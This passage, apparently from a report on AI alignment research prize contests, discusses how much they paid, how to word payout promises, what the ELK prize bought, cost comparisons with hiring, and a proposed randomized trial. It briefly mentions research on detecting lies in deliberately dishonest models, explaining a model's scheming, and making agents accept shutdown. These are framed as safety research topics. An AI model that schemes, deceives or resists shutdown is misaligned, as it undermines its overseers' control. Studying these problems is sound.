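| ARC Prize, 2026, ARC-AGI-2 only | Still open | $425,000, plus a $200,000 bonus | Not yet decided | At least $500,000 promised |

The 2025 ARC Prize total assumes that all five runners-up received $2,500. The Worldviews Contest total leaves out the separate $75,000 award.

None of the first three contests paid its top prize. Their largest payments were 40%, 5% and 16% of the amounts they had advertised. Three contests are too few to show what usually happens, but a sensible entrant who has seen these figures will heavily discount the next offer of "up to $100,000". This affects even organizers who fully intend to pay, and they can counter it only by promising something in addition to a maximum.

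### Promises to put in writing

A maximum payout limits what the funder can lose but guarantees entrants nothing, so the most useful addition is a minimum payout for the best entries, even if they are all disappointing. The Inverse Scaling Prize could have guaranteed a fifth of its $250,000 without paying out more than it did. Its organizers couldn't have known that beforehand, so the minimum should be an amount the funder could accept losing on poor entries. It should also be small compared with the top prize, or people like Mara will have little reason to keep working.

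Organizers should state the minimum and the expected range wherever they state the maximum, including in any message they ask people to forward. An honest version for AI Alignment Awards would have been only slightly longer: "Most prizes will be $1,000 to $20,000, with up to $100,000 for an exceptional entry."

The rules should also state what happens to unspent prize money. If it returns to the organization that judges the entries, that organization gains whenever its judges withhold a prize, and even scrupulous judges will find it hard to prove that this didn't influence them. The money could instead go back to an outside funder or into a later round, in which case the rules should name that round and set a deadline for opening it.

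Sharing the unspent money among the near misses weakens the incentive to aim for a full solution, because it narrows the gap between the top prize and the near-miss payout. If ten near misses split an unclaimed $100,000, each would receive $20,000 instead of the usual $10,000. Mara's extra 60 hours would then be worth 5% × $80,000, or $4,000, instead of $4,500. With only two near misses, each would receive $60,000, and her extra hours would be worth $2,000. Sharing the money would also give everyone who had already submitted a near miss a reason to hope that nobody solved the problem.

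Finally, the funder should name the people who decide on the top prize and say how many of them must agree. It should decide beforehand whether advisors, employees and their co-authors can enter. At least one judge should come from outside the organizers' circle, mainly to confirm that the panel applied the published condition and not a stricter one it thought of later. If the judges withhold the prize, they should say which part of the condition the best entry failed. The Inverse Scaling Prize gave a general reason, which didn't tell entrants what separated a $5,000 task from a $20,000 one.

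For a contest with $250,000 to spend, the promises could be as short as this:

> We will pay at least $50,000 to the best entries, even if none meets the condition for the $100,000 prize. Three named judges, one from outside our organization, will decide by majority whether an entry meets it. If none does, they will publish which part of the condition the best entry failed. Any money left over will fund a second round that opens within 12 months, or will return to the donor.

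Organizers who worry that written promises will leave them no room to respond to the entries they receive can write rules that set only a minimum number of small prizes. The Inverse Scaling Prize planned for at most ten third prizes but paid eleven, which doesn't seem to have made anyone worse off. The condition for the top prize should be neither loosened nor tightened once the contest has opened, because people use it to decide how long to work.

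## Checking what the partial payments bought

A funder that has paid out as promised still has to find out whether the money did any good. It can count several things, but each count includes some work that would have happened without the payments.

| What the funder counts | What the count can't show without a comparison group |
|---|---|
| Ideas that were new to the judges | Whether somebody would soon have found them anyway |
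| Later papers on the problem | Whether their authors responded to the prize or just to the published problem |
| People who moved into the field | Whether they were already on their way |
| Hours that judges spent | What the judges would have achieved in that time |

### What happened to the ideas

The Alignment Research Center didn't say which ELK submissions contained something new to it, or how many did. A LessWrong moderator later wrote that he wasn't aware of any proposed solution that anyone had considered incredibly promising, or at least not a new one. In the comments under the center's results, a $10,000 winner was unsure how promising their own method was in practice. This doesn't mean that the judges broke their rules, which offered $5,000 for a proposal that failed in a new way.

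A better test of the ideas is whether the center went on to use them. Most of the winning proposals changed how the reporter is trained, for instance by rewarding useful answers or penalizing sudden changes. By late 2022 the center had turned to explaining the predictor's behavior instead. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes this plan using the same example of the diamond and the cameras. Roughly, researchers would first find out why the predictor usually predicts that the cameras will show a diamond. Normally, the reason is that a diamond is there. If the predictor makes the same prediction in a new case and the usual explanation doesn't account for it, something unusual is producing the picture, and the system raises an alarm.

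That plan needs an exact definition of an explanation, so the Alignment Research Center made formalizing the presumption of independence a central problem. This presumption is the habit of treating quantities as unrelated until someone finds a reason they aren't. For example, someone who knows only that 10% of days are windy and 20% are rainy would guess that 2% are both.

This work doesn't recognizably use any of the winning strategies. Abram Demski's entry perhaps comes closest, because it altered the predictor's internal state to test the reporter. But the center had suspected from the start that a solution would require looking inside the model, so the resemblance is poor evidence that the center borrowed from him.

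The failed entries may still have been useful as evidence that the problem has no simple solution. After the contest Mark Xu, one of the center's researchers, wrote that about nine months of work had mostly ruled out a solution by some "simple trick". Suppose the center began with a 20% credence that such a trick existed, and thought that if it did, 197 proposals would have a 70% chance of including it. When none does, the credence should fall to about 7%. But failed entries are weaker evidence when they are similar, and these entrants had all read the same report and their proposals converged. If that cuts the chance of finding the trick to 20%, the credence falls only to about 17%.

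Xu still put the chance of a complete solution that holds up in the worst case at about one in three. Another commenter thought that insisting on the worst case was a mistake because it excluded the most promising approaches. If so, the failed entries provide little evidence about which methods would work on the systems people build.

### ELK research in 2025 and 2026

The problem is still open, and the center's home page, in a copy kept by Longterm Wiki, refers readers to the ELK report for its broader agenda. According to Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, the current goal is to predict a network's outputs by reasoning about how it works, at least as accurately as by running it on many samples. Christiano returned to lead the center in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives a less than even chance that explaining a network's behavior is not much harder than producing it by training,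 and about a 10% chance that the center reaches its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labor obsolete. If the approach fails, he sees a significant probability of finding out within 6 to 12 months. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* includes the objection that nobody has shown how to explain a model's scheming reliably without also explaining everything else that doesn't affect its performance. Someone who had rejoined the center replied that its answers were much clearer in 2026 than in 2025, though perhaps not more comforting. Other groups work on related problems with existing models. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a November 2025 study that tested techniques for eliciting honesty and detecting lies on a varied set of deliberately dishonest models. EleutherAI's *Interpreting Across Time* describes a project to extract what a model knows directly from its activations.

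A count of later papers would probably include both of these projects, but it would be wrong to credit the prize with either. The ELK report came out before the contest and would have attracted researchers without the prize.

### Three people who won money

Sam Marks was a mathematics PhD student at Harvard when he won the largest ELK prize. In 2023 he and Max Tegmark published *The Geometry of Truth*, which looks for patterns in a language model's activations that separate true statements from false ones. He later joined Anthropic. The paper is close to ELK in subject but doesn't use the penalty on sudden changes that his contest entry proposed. Funders hope to see careers like his after a partial-credit award, but one would expect the same career from a talented mathematician who was already interested enough to read the ELK report, even without the prize.

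Jacob Hilton was a researcher at OpenAI when he won money for two ELK proposals, and he had already co-written *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of whether language models repeat common misconceptions. He later moved to the Alignment Research Center, and *Returning to ARC* lists him as vice president of research. If the contest led to that hire, it may have been worth more to the center than all the proposals. But Christiano had also worked at OpenAI, until 2021, so the center could have found Hilton without the contest.

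Elliott Thornley, then a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, won $16,000 for his entry on shutdown. In February 2023, while the contest was open, he published the post *There are no coherence theorems*, in which he argued that agents can have incomplete preferences without being open to exploitation. His entry relied on this idea.

He has kept working on the proposal. After *The Shutdown Problem*, he and several co-authors published *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024). They trained simple agents in small grid worlds with a reward that favors varied choices, and the agents learned to vary how long they ran while still collecting rewards. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) defends the general approach. This is a better record of follow-up than any ELK strategy has, although success in a grid world is only slight evidence about capable systems.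 We also can't tell from it what effect the $16,000 had, because he was writing about incomplete preferences before he won.

Other winners were established researchers too. Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar, who shared an ELK prize, worked at DeepMind. Thane Ruthenis had won an ELK prize before his award from AI Alignment Awards. The first prize may have encouraged him to continue, or he may have won both because of the same ability.

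To settle any of this, the center would have to follow people it didn't pay as well as the winners, and it probably still has their email addresses. The 24 honorable mentions are an obvious comparison for the 32 prizes, since the judges were unsure about several decisions near the line between them, but both groups are very small. If half the prizewinners and 9 of the 24 others now worked in alignment, the gap would be 12.5 percentage points with a standard error of about 13, so chance could easily explain it.

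### What else $274,000 could buy

A fair comparison includes the money and time spent running the contest. *Rising to the challenge*, a report on prizes for international development, notes that a funder is likely to spend money on design and management even before it awards anything. For ELK, the contest mainly took up the judges' time, which they would otherwise have spent on research into the same problem.

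The calculation below needs several guesses. If people sent in as many proposals each as in the first round, the 197 proposals came from about 164 people. Suppose each person spent the 20 hours Ajeya Cotra had predicted for herself, half of them on understanding the report. Suppose also that judging took 2 hours per proposal, at $100 an hour, and that a full-time researcher costs $150,000 a year, including overheads, and works 2,000 hours.

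| | Contest | Hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $313,400 | $313,400 |
| Hours spent understanding the report | 1,640 | 20 or so |
| Hours spent developing ideas | 1,970 | About 4,160 |
| Cost per hour of developing ideas | $159 | $75 |

On these figures, the money would have paid two researchers for about a year each, and they would have spent twice as many hours developing ideas as the contest entrants did. The contest is cheaper per hour only if a researcher costs more than about $318,000 a year. A funder can compare that figure with a current salary.

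The contest looks worse if many of its hours came from people who already worked on alignment. Rethink Priorities quotes a colleague's warning that a prize may only move such people from one problem to another. If half the ELK hours would have gone into equally useful alignment research anyway, each additional hour cost $318.

But the center wanted more than hours of work, and the contest also let it see how well about 164 people could handle the problem. Hiring two employees would have given it evidence about only two people, whom it would have had to choose first. If one of the 164 became an excellent researcher because of the contest, the price per hour hardly matters, so it would be very useful to know whether Hilton or Marks would have arrived without the contest.

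Rethink Priorities estimated a cost of about $570 per research hour for a much larger prize, assuming that $100 million attracted 175,000 hours. By the guesses above, ELK cost about $87 per hour, counting the hours spent reading. Both figures are costs per hour of attention and don't measure the quality of the work.

### What reviews of prizes conclude

A separate review by Rethink Priorities, *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?* (2022), found only a few prize studies with a convincing comparison group. One of these estimated how prizes with a goal set in advance affected innovation itself. It covered nearly 2,000 awards made by the Royal Agricultural Society of England between 1839 and 1939, and in one analysis an additional medal was associated with 8% more patents. The reviewers trusted the direction of the effect but doubted that the result generalized well to modern prizes.

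A study of the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles, is more useful as a model for alignment contests. In a sample of over 1,600 scientists, it compared participants with similar scientists who didn't take part, before and after the race. In the ten years afterwards, participants had 31% more distinct co-authors per year than the comparison group and were more likely to publish with people from other disciplines. The study covered everyone who took part, so it didn't depend on following winners. Still, people who choose to enter a race may differ from similar-looking colleagues in unrecorded ways, and the reviewers didn't know how wider collaboration relates to the amount or quality of innovation.

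Rethink Priorities found stronger evidence for recognition prizes, which honor work already done. In the five to ten years after researchers won one, their topic had about 40% more publications and 37% more new researchers than comparable topics. Another study found that scientists working close to a prizewinner received fewer citations, so prizes may draw some attention away from neighboring work.

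The review offers little guidance on setting tiers. The size of the cash award was only weakly related to innovation, prestigious medals seemed to motivate people more, and no way of dividing the money was clearly best. In the comments under *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation*, one of the reviewers said they had concentrated on large prizes and weren't sure what worked for small ones, but could imagine money mattering more in small, unglamorous contests. The findings therefore may not apply to a $1,000 honorable mention, which is about as small as alignment awards get.

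The abstract of another review, reproduced in The Living Library's *The Impact of Innovation Inducement Prizes*, describes a consensus that prizes complement other support for innovation rather than replace it. It also notes that a badly designed prize can do harm. The consensus fits the cost comparison, where hiring bought more hours and the contest reached more people.

### A trial that could isolate partial credit

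None of these studies compares a contest that pays for partial answers with an otherwise identical one that doesn't. A randomized trial could make that comparison. Nesta's *Challenge Works' 10 must-reads on prizes* mentions randomized trials run on software contests, so there is some precedent.

A funder with a new conceptual problem could invite people from many university departments and assign each department at random to one of three groups:

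- **No contest.** People receive the report on the problem and an address for sending ideas.
- **Top prize only.** They receive the same report, a deadline, a promise of feedback, and an offer of $50,000 for a solution.
- **Top prize and partial credit.** They receive all of this, plus an offer of $5,000 for any proposal that survives the listed counterexamples.

The difference between the first two groups shows the effect of holding a contest, and the difference between the last two shows the effect of adding partial credit. Assigning whole departments to the same group keeps colleagues from learning that they have different offers, although people at different universities will still hear about each other's. One panel should judge all the entries without knowing which group they came from, because the judges may otherwise be more generous to entries from the group that expects to be paid.

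After judging, the funder should pay $5,000 for every qualifying entry, including those from people who hadn't been promised anything. This is fair, and because qualifying entrants in all three groups will have received the same amount, the funder can attribute differences in what the groups do later to the offer rather than to the money. The funder can only do this once, because people in the next trial will expect to be paid even if they aren't promised anything.

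The trial would have to be large. Suppose 4% of people offered only the top prize submit a qualifying entry, which is optimistic, and partial credit raises this to 8%. The funder would need about 550 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. People in the same department resemble each other, so each adds less information. With 20 people per department and a correlation of 0.05 between colleagues, the funder would need about 1,070 people, or 54 departments, per group. If 2% of the first group also qualify, the funder will owe about $750,000 for qualifying entries, almost three times what ELK paid out.

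Even that wouldn't reveal much about careers. If partial credit raised the share of people working on alignment two years later from 2% to 3%, the funder would need nearly 4,000 people per group to detect the difference, before allowing for departments. The trial therefore makes most sense for a funder that plans to spend several million dollars on contests, or for several funders who agree to share the cost.

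It would also not show whether any improvement came from the extra money offered to the partial-credit group or from the different kind of prize. To test this, a fourth group could be offered the same average amount, paid as a flat sum for any serious attempt. If that group did just as well, the funder could stop sorting entries into tiers.

The funder should ask people who didn't enter why they didn't. They may have been unable to afford weeks of unpaid work, misunderstood what the judges wanted, or doubted that the judges would treat them fairly. A larger prize might help with the first problem but probably not with the other two, and the funder can't tell from the number of entries which problems kept people out.

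A funder with only one small contest can use a lottery for borderline entries. The judges set aside the entries they can't confidently place above or below the bar for payment, and pay a random half of them. Comparing the two halves later shows the effect of receiving the money, but not whether the offer attracted better entries. With 20 such entries the result would be very uncertain, but several contests could combine their results if they kept the same records. Each would need a private list of all its entrants and a short form for them to fill in before the results come out. On the form, entrants would report how many hours they spent, what they would otherwise have worked on, and whether the organizers may contact them in two years.
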